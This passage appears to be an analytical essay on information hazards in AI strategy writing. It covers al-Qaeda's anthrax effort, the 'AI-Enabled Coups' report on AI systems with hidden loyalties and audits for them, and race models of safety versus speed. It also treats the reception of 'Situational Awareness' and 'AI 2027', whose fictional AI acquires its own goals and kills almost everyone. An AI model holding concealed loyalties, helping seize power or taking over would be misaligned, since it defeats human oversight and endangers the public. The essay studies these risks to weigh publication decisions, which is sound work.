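The programme began in May 1999 under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri wanted to hire a specialist, and a Pakistani microbiologist began looking for a dangerous strain of anthrax. In his letters, the microbiologist reported that he had failed to obtain one and complained about a lack of money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in science took over and worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion in October 2001.

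Accounts differ on how far the group got. The Combating Terrorism Center's article emphasises its failure to recruit scientists with access to collections of microbes. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an American government inquiry, found that the biological programme was further along than intelligence agencies had believed before the war. It described reports that al-Qaeda had acquired several biological agents and grown one of them, but warned that they might be unreliable. It confirmed that the group had no large-scale biological weapons capability.

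Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on the subject, was more definite. According to the Deccan Herald, he said al-Qaeda had acquired deadly strains before September 2001 but had apparently not turned them into a weapon. The Belfer Center's summary of his report says Zawahiri ran the project personally and intended a mass-casualty attack in the United States. Harmouch also writes that the group obtained strains, and that only the invasion stopped the work. Leitenberg (2006), however, argued in *Bioterrorism, hyped* that people were systematically and deliberately exaggerating the risk of biological terrorism.

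On any of these accounts, the warnings reached a willing attacker who lacked the ability to use them quickly. No biological attack followed, but the expected harm was still above zero because the programme might have succeeded with more time or a better scientist. The warnings may also have led governments to prepare, and nobody has compared that benefit with the harm.

The claim that attracted Zawahiri was also misleading. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment, yet it obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax and failed to spread it effectively. An accurate warning would have included these difficulties and might have interested him less. Authors who exaggerate how easily someone could cause a disaster, perhaps to get officials' attention, may therefore mislead those officials and make an attack more likely.

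### The report on AI-enabled coups

A recent strategy paper has a more obvious hazard. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. It argues that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

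*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do their work might be loyal only to the head of an institution, or might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few insiders might also have exclusive access to systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks.

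Most readers could not use research on AI-enabled coups to stage one, because they do not control powerful AI systems. Some of those who do will have thought of the idea already. A ruler who fears his own army, for example, can see the appeal of soldiers who always obey without reading a report. The main concern is readers who have access to a powerful system but have not yet considered its political uses, such as a senior official or a company executive. There are probably few of them, but one could do enormous harm, so even a small increase in the probability of a coup would matter.

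The report also includes specific measures for defenders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, increase their oversight of AI projects and buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Few organisations build the most advanced systems, so a few decisions could put several of these measures in place. It is much less certain that an audit could find a well-hidden loyalty.

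Tom Davidson and his coauthors announced *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. They called the risk comparable in importance to a takeover by AI systems themselves but much more neglected. They also urged readers, especially those in AI companies and governments, to act on it, and directed them to 15 pages of countermeasures. Davidson later discussed the report in interviews, including *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP.

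If few defenders have thought about AI-enabled coups, there is good reason to warn them, but publishing is also more hazardous because some potential attackers may not have thought about such coups either. The argument for publishing is strongest if attackers have already thought about these coups more than defenders have. That is plausible, since people who hold power have more reason than most to think about how to keep it.

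A private warning would also work badly in this case. Someone who finds a software flaw can tell the company first, because the company normally wants to fix it. The equivalent here would be to tell the head of an AI company or a government, who might be planning the coup. Employees, legislators, judges and rival companies are the ones who could object, and each is more likely to do so if they expect others to recognise the danger too. Private briefings would reach only some of them.

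In public discussion, a commenter on the Alignment Forum also suggested that AI companies avoid keeping "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Companies could make such a model when a safety test required it and delete it afterwards. Another commenter thought it might be easy to interest governments in the subject. That would help if officials wanted to limit their own power, but could do harm if they wanted obedient AI for themselves.

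Publishing the general argument and the list of countermeasures seems likely to help defenders more than attackers, although nobody has measured either effect. The case for publishing a detailed account of how to hide a loyalty from auditors would be weaker, because most employees and legislators do not need that information to demand an audit, and the specialists who design the audits could share it privately.

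## Effects on competition between developers and between states

A work that warns of powerful AI usually has to explain why the AI would be powerful. If it does this well, some readers may decide to build the AI first, even without malicious intent. An official may believe both that AI could escape human control and that a rival government would use it to dominate other countries. She may then see a faster programme run by people she trusts as her safest option. If an official in the rival government reads the same work and reasons the same way, each side's programme will confirm the other's fears.

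Shevlane and Dafoe's framework deals with readers who gain the ability to do something dangerous. But the readers who can speed up a race are mostly companies and governments that already have that ability, and strategy research gives them a reason to hurry. Some people believe that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sped up the race by helping to inspire the founding of AI companies.

### Safety and speed in "Racing to the Precipice"

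Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

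A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That gain usually matters less than differences in capability when µ is large, but it can easily decide the race when µ is small.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choices.

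- **No information.** No team knows any capability, including its own, so each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes the team's own AI less safe, which costs it ε/*n* because it cares about this only if it wins. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.
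- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take fewer precautions because they are unlikely to win, and so unlikely to suffer from having made their own AI less safe.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. The leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

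In the public case, suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The second team would prefer a nearly 20% chance of its own success to the leader's success, which it values at nothing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3. The second team could then draw level only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins the race, with a 70% chance of disaster.

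The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives. But learning more does not always increase the danger. With low enmity and a small µ, as in the third row, the teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. The paper's abstract simplifies this by presenting the danger as rising with everything the teams learn.

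When µ is large, public information is more dangerous than private information. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Under public information, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind, a situation that remains fairly common.

Armstrong and colleagues describe their result as an information hazard. The harm comes from each team making the best choice for itself using true information, without anyone misusing that information in the ordinary sense. They thought the no-information case was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That case describes developers less well now that they can compare their systems on public tests.

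### How much a small lead matters

In this model the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes that assumption. The Centre for the Governance of AI published a version of the paper as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Their model has two states, with capability, safety and enmity defined much as before. A state's probability of winning is now 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race and the lead is the state's score minus its rival's. Suppose two equally capable states both start from complete safety, and one drops half its precautions to gain a lead of 0.5. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% if *m* is 1, and to 95% if *m* is 6. If *m* is 0, the winner is random and neither state has any reason to reduce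 its precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the same three information settings. They confirmed that states are at least as safe when they know nothing as when they know only their own capabilities. But whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on decisiveness. In one plotted example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private information was more dangerous when decisiveness (*m*) was below 6, and public information was more dangerous above that.

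Public information can reduce danger if it shows states that they are far apart in AI development, because they then compete less, but it can increase danger if it shows that they are close. Closely matched states will cut their precautions if a small lead is likely to win, but if research is unpredictable enough, they will find that a slightly better chance of winning is not worth the added risk of disaster. An accurate comparison of two countries' AI programmes is therefore most dangerous to publish when the countries are close, hostile and confident that they know how to turn more effort into progress.

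Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical examples. In 1957, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about Soviet production. The United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

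The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had the opposite effect, showing the United States that a close rival was ahead. The American government gave new priority to its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke a race with its rivals. These cases do not test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it and nobody measured decisiveness in any of them.

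In another version of the model, the loser's work can also cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, because caution still slows each state down just as much but gives it less control over whether a disaster happens.

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI companies regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to the earlier model's prediction. They also advised readers not to change their minds too much because of any single model, including their own.

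### Arguments about the prize

Both models deal with facts about capabilities, and the competitors in them already know how much they value winning and how bad a disaster would be. Strategy research consists mostly of arguments, many of them meant to change these judgements.

Enmity gives a rough way to include these effects. Suppose a government values its own success at 100 units, a rival's success at 40 and a disaster at 0. If the rival wins, the government loses 60 of the 100 units between the best and worst outcomes, so its enmity is 0.6. Now suppose the government reads a paper and concludes that a disaster would be much worse, at −100. It would still lose 60 units if the rival won, but the best and worst outcomes are now 200 units apart, so its enmity falls to 0.3.

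For two such governments in competition, with µ at 2 and each knowing only its own capability, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a 21% chance of disaster before they read the paper and 14% afterwards. If the paper had instead convinced them that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, enmity would have risen to 1 and the chance of disaster to 33%. A paper could also attract new competitors. In the earlier table, going from two teams to five raised the chance of disaster from 33% to 67% when each team knew only its own capability.

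An argument that an AI race is self-defeating could make the race safer. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. A government that accepts this has less to gain from finishing first. The argument is likely to help more if published than if circulated in a private memo, because it helps most when it is common knowledge among rivals.

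A single work of strategy research often describes both an enormous prize and an enormous danger. A reader who believes in the prize and doubts the danger will want to develop AI faster. Even an author who gives both equal space has little control over which one a busy official remembers.

### Bostrom on openness

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), examined what happens when AI developers share more of their work. He was most worried about sharing source code and scientific findings, because this helps weaker developers catch up. In a close race, the leader may be unable to pause for safety work or to use a safety measure that makes its system slower. For example, if an AI needs six months of safety work after it is otherwise finished, a leader who does that work may lose to a less careful developer.

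Strategy research rarely contains code or algorithms, so this objection seldom applies to it directly. Bostrom's judgement about openness on capabilities and expected progress is more relevant. He thought this openness would help governments and the public prepare, and would direct more money to safety if the risk turned out to be high. It could also intensify a race, and would make it easier for a government to see when to take over a leading project. He called the overall effect mixed.

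He was more favourable to openness about developers' goals, plans and governance. Competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to sacrifice safety to beat it. In the models' terms, such openness can reduce enmity. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, provided it did not reveal too much else.

Bostrom's distinctions suggest that publishing a plan for sharing the benefits of AI is less likely to intensify a race than publishing a forecast of which country will be ahead. However, he described his analysis as preliminary, and it covers what developers disclose, whereas many strategy papers come from outsiders.

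### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page online essay. He had worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and the company had fired him two months earlier. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could arrive by 2027. He expected AGI to then speed up AI research and lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability.

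His chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast. China was behind, but he thought it could catch up by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and by stealing algorithms from poorly protected American companies.

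Aschenbrenner also presented winning as a way to stay safe. He thought developers might need to stop for six months at a critical point, which a two-year lead over China would allow but a two-month lead would not. He dismissed hopes for an early safety treaty as fanciful, because each side would be too tempted to break it. In his plan, the United States and its allies would get ahead and then use their position to impose safety rules on everyone else.

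The claim that a longer lead makes everyone safer is consistent with the models in the public-information case, where the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. But an essay arguing that neither side can risk losing may also increase enmity. If enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader needs twice the lead to be equally safe. Aschenbrenner's claim that AI will improve along predictable trends could increase the danger further by convincing governments that the race is decisive and that extra effort will reliably produce a lead.

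Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised the essay for a general audience within three weeks of its publication, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discussed it critically. Fortune (2025) reported that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had praised it on social media and that policymakers and national security officials had passed it around. Fortune did not name those officials or identify any decision they had made because of the essay.

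Its influence on investors is better documented. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund based on the same ideas, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Graham Duncan, who invested in the fund and advises it, told Fortune that he found the essay provocative. He also said that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that frightened investors in January 2025, a large technology fund kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." The effect on AI development is less clear, because a fund that buys existing shares pays the previous owners, not the companies.

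Critics accused Aschenbrenner of helping to create the race he described. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that the story of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that treating AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, wrote that Aschenbrenner's essay might spur China to act, although he thought some of its proposals for better security at AI companies were easy improvements. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, praised the essay highly but worried that people who wanted to speed up AI at all costs would use it, whatever Aschenbrenner believed.

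Sholto Douglas, a friend of Aschenbrenner's who works at Anthropic, defended the hedge fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to gain a credible voice by backing his beliefs with money. Other safety researchers agreed with most of the predictions and were glad they reached more people. An AI governance expert told Fortune that the ideas were already widely accepted inside the leading companies. If so, the essay deserves little credit or blame for the ideas, but it may deserve some for bringing them to Washington.

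The essay can also have caused at most part of the American concern about an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competition in 2018. In 2021, a national commission called for much higher military spending on AI, and in October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. All of this happened before Aschenbrenner published anything on the subject.

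The evidence for later effects is weaker. A US government commission proposed an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. One commenter in the forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* thought it likely that Aschenbrenner had influenced the proposal. Its timing and content are consistent with that, but people had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for years. According to Transformer, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI. A citation of Aschenbrenner in the commission's work, or testimony from someone who wrote the proposal, would be much stronger evidence.

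American politicians have continued to talk about a race. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported Senator Ted Cruz's view that beating China should take priority over regulating AI. Yet the government has gone against some of the main advice in Aschenbrenner's essay. The same report describes plans to let American companies sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that in November 2025 the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, although Aschenbrenner had warned against building critical AI infrastructure in the Gulf. An administration simply following the essay would probably have done neither. It may have adopted the language of a race and ignored the reasoning about safety, as Aaronson feared, but it could have found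 that language in many other places.

There is also little sign that the essay prompted China to pursue AGI. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. A five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop AGI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that China was taking a different approach to AI from the United States. This evidence would not reveal secret programmes, and it does not rule out a later reaction to American policy.

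Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI races, calls the story of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He and Stephen Cave were among the scholars who warned in 2018 that technology races could create serious global risks. If he is right about China, much of the harm from *Situational Awareness* would be strategic confusion rather than an information hazard, which requires true information. The Transformer article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the American government's talk of a race for global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

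On the available evidence, *Situational Awareness* probably strengthened a belief that many powerful Americans already held. An estimate of its effects should count only how much it strengthened that belief.

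## Effects on public opinion and policy

Most readers of a popular work on AI risk will never build an AI system or negotiate a treaty, but they vote, and the officials they elect read some of the same works. Such a work may make readers more worried about AI. It may also provoke a backlash, damage trust in its authors if a forecast turns out to be wrong, or draw attention away from other harms. One work can have all of these effects, so an author has to estimate each separately. The best experimental evidence is on whether such works draw attention away from other harms.

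### Attention to other harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The worry is that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes.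 In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest did not change their ratings. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, but the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

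One result did suggest that headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read such headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop, and its participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

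This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people care less about present harms, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, while a parliamentary committee has limited hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the experiments and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

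*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions a common version of the institutional argument, which holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that these distract from current harms. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did increase investment, the added investment would not necessarily reduce attention to current harms.

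Drawing attention away from other issues does harm only to the extent that the attention would have achieved something. It would do harm, for example, if a committee dropped a promising inquiry into biased hiring software to hold a vague hearing on superintelligence. But the two concerns may help each other if both lead to the same rule, such as independent testing before release. To estimate the effect, an author would need to know which officials, journalists or funders might change what they work on, and opinion surveys do not show that.

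### How much messages raise concern

Longer and more personal exposure seems to change people's views more than headlines do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more.

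A before-and-after survey cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked the same question again in a room where everyone has just heard a speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend, and its median estimate was already 50%. The shift is probably an upper limit on how much the same arguments would move a random member of the public.

Existential risk also has to compete with the public's other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

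This method ranks messages against each other, so it does not show that the existential messages failed to change anyone's mind. People who choose a message in a survey also may not sign a petition. The researchers work for advocacy and policy organisations that want the public to act, so they had a practical interest in the ranking but no obvious reason to want existential risk at the bottom. They also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Together, these results suggest that many people agree this is a concern when asked but seldom think about it otherwise.

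The nearest large experiment on whether stories persuade better than arguments is about climate change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared a factual report with AI-generated letters written as if from a person living in the future or from the reader's own future child. Among 1,654 participants, neither kind of letter did detectably better than the report at raising support for climate policies or willingness to donate. Because all participants were given something to read, the experiment could not measure what may be a story's main advantage, which is that people choose to read it and send it to their friends.

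Nobody has shown that any of these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up survey, and the Harvard study covers a single event. By contrast, Hjort and colleagues waited more than a year before checking whether Brazilian municipalities had acted on research. For an author who wants to influence a vote next year, it is safer to assume that much of an effect measured straight after reading will have faded, although nobody knows how much.

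More public concern about AI risk is useful if it builds support for measures that lower the risk and officials can act on that support. It can do harm if it leads to a hurried law that protects nobody, or if people conclude that disaster is certain and stop trying to prevent it. It can also strengthen the case for racing ahead of a rival.

### What "AI 2027" set out to do

The fullest recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published online in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

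AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over most programming in early 2027 and then speed up AI research itself. China steals one of the systems. By late 2027, researchers at OpenBrain have signs that their latest AI has goals of its own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, the company pauses long enough to make its AI safe, partly by luck.

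In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that many people thought AI might take over, but few had worked through what that would look like. He hoped a detailed scenario would give critics something specific to dispute and help people who agreed with it decide what to work on. He and his colleagues also wanted to reach a wide audience, and he thought a story would feel more real than an abstract argument and that more people would finish it. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander hoped the scenario would make a forecast of three to five years seem plausible, or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed.

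These aims conflict. Kokotajlo said the scenario differed from fiction because he was trying to predict events, not to entertain or prove a point. But the features that attracted a wide audience, such as the spying and the vote, may also have determined what readers remembered.

### Who read it and what they took from it

Within a few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and 166,000 had watched one long interview about it. The number of people who read the scenario is certainly smaller than the number of visitors, since a visit may last ten seconds. The authors spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. They also appeared on a *New York Times* technology podcast and on the show of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster.

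The clearest response from a senior official came from JD Vance, the American vice president, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

LessWrong commenters disagreed about what this meant. One thought the scenario had failed because its most powerful known reader had taken it as a story about competition with China. Another called the answer an immensely positive outcome for a single piece of writing. Washington had treated new technologies as contests with China for a decade, yet the vice president did not dismiss a pause.

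Both readings fit the interview, and neither commenter knew what Vance would have said without the scenario. His remarks show that he had heard of the scenario, but nothing on record shows that it changed a decision. The authors also ran more than 30 role-playing exercises based on the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, participants included congressional staffers, journalists and researchers at leading AI companies. Playing a government official for four hours may change a staffer's thinking more than reading does, but nobody has published a test of that.

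Chinese readers often saw an altered version of the scenario. In the first days after publication, researchers examined nine articles, videos and discussions on Chinese-language platforms. One article, which appeared on the mainstream news sites Sina Finance and The Paper, printed a timeline of the scenario that left out every event involving China, including the theft of the American AI. Someone else uploaded only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, so the video ended before they discussed the race with China. The original website remained accessible from China, so the researchers suspected that most of the cuts were self-censorship.

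Most of these items had few viewers. An exception was a discussion that drew about 155,000 views on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Many contributors complained that the scenario made China the villain, and some suspected that its purpose was to influence American policy.

The shortened timeline may have been less provocative than the original, since it warned about AI without accusing anyone of theft. It also left out much of the explanation of why the company in the story finds it so hard to stop. An author who wants to reach readers in a rival country should therefore estimate the effect of the version those readers are likely to see. None of this coverage shows what Chinese officials thought.

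### Backlash and polarisation

Publishing a forecast often attracts useful criticism. The AI Futures Project received detailed objections to its claims about Chinese progress, research bottlenecks and the model behind its dates. It conceded that it had implemented one part of the model in a "quick-and-dirty" way and should explain more clearly how much its conclusions depended on that part.

Backlash does harm when readers reject a claim the author did not make. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) says that both *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That fits the book's title, but *AI 2027* has an ending in which people survive, and its authors called it one of many possible futures. They added the second ending partly because they feared that a single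 one would make them seem more certain than they were. If an academic critic can still read it as claiming near-certainty, many casual readers probably will too.

Political polarisation would be more serious. Once people associate a concern with one party, the other may oppose even sensible measures. There is little evidence that AI risk works have had this effect. Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential messages did poorly with almost every group of Americans, which is discouraging for campaigners but does not indicate a partisan divide. The authors' appearances in both liberal and conservative media may have helped prevent one. The subject could quickly become partisan if a prominent politician adopted or attacked it, and a survey taken beforehand would not capture that change.

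### A forecast with a date in its title

When work on the scenario began, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by 2027. By publication, he had moved that date to 2028. Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because it would have been annoying to change. Other team members expected the explosion later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

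The most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the year by which it will probably have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the rest to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has an 80% chance of happening later, and the total probability does not pass 50% until 2030.

Writing a scenario one likely step at a time adds to the problem. The AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A writer who includes only likely events will leave all three out. Yet any of them could slow AI development. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

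The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published *Thoughts on AI 2027* soon afterwards. In it, Max Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast. He wished the authors had warned of this more visibly than in places such as a footnote. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that 2027 would be "a mess", with many people criticising whatever the scenario had got wrong.

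Some of the scenario's early predictions were measurable. It forecast that by mid-2025 AI systems would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. A reader who checked in August 2025 found scores of about 60% and 75%. In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and judged most of the others to be on schedule.

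When a forecast event doesn't happen, how much trust readers should lose in the authors depends on what they think the authors claimed. For example, a reader might be evenly divided between the authors' view, that superhuman AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, and a sceptic's view, that the chance is 2%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the reader's confidence in the authors' view should fall from 50% to 45%, because that outcome had an 80% chance under the authors' view and a 98% chance under the sceptic's. But if the reader thought the authors were 90% sure of 2027, it should fall to about 9%.

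Losing trust in an overconfident forecaster is healthy, but it becomes harmful when readers also discard arguments that never depended on the predicted date or stop listening to other people who warn about AI. Putting a year in the title makes this harm more likely, though it surely helped the scenario spread.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it helps make it come true, and self-defeating if publishing it helps prevent what it describes. People have accused both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* of being self-fulfilling. An executive might cite *AI 2027* to investors as proof that enormous profits are near, or an official might cite it as a reason not to slow down.

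In a footnote, AI 2027 acknowledges that some people mix prediction with recommendation to bring about what they predict, but emphatically denies doing so: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". The scenario could still have that effect, and Kokotajlo told Sun that this possibility worried him seriously and kept him up at night a bit. He expected AI companies to use the scenario to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety.

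He replied that companies would do these things anyway and find some other justification, and that people needed to know where AI was heading. He said that if a bus is heading for a cliff, it would be silly to keep quiet in case the driver accelerates.

The first reply applies to the benefits too, since some officials and journalists would have heard the warning elsewhere. But there is a good reason to discount the harm more heavily in this case. Kokotajlo said that many people inside AI companies already expected something like *AI 2027* and were too busy to write about it. If so, the companies learned little from the scenario, while outsiders learned a good deal. The argument is weaker for officials, who were also outsiders and had the power to speed up AI development.

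If events come to resemble the scenario, people will disagree about whether the scenario influenced them or only predicted them, and the resemblance alone will do little to resolve this. In an invented example, a government has a 30% chance of creating a joint oversight committee with an AI company, and the scenario raises this to 33%. If the committee is created, there is only about a 9% chance (3 ÷ 33) that it would not have existed without the scenario, assuming that the scenario never put anyone off the idea.

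The scenario's details would give better evidence of its influence, because the authors had to invent many that they considered unlikely. Lifland, for instance, recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. Events that follow a trend could match the scenario by chance, but a government plan that copied one of its arbitrary details would suggest that someone had used the scenario. Memos and investor pitches that cite it would be stronger evidence still, particularly if earlier drafts from the same people had recommended something else. Forecasts by people who had not read the scenario would show how predictable the events were.

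Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is a useful comparison. In this 2021 blog post, he predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024. The restrictions came in 2022, but the post seems very unlikely to have caused them. He also thought dozens of other people could have written something as accurate.

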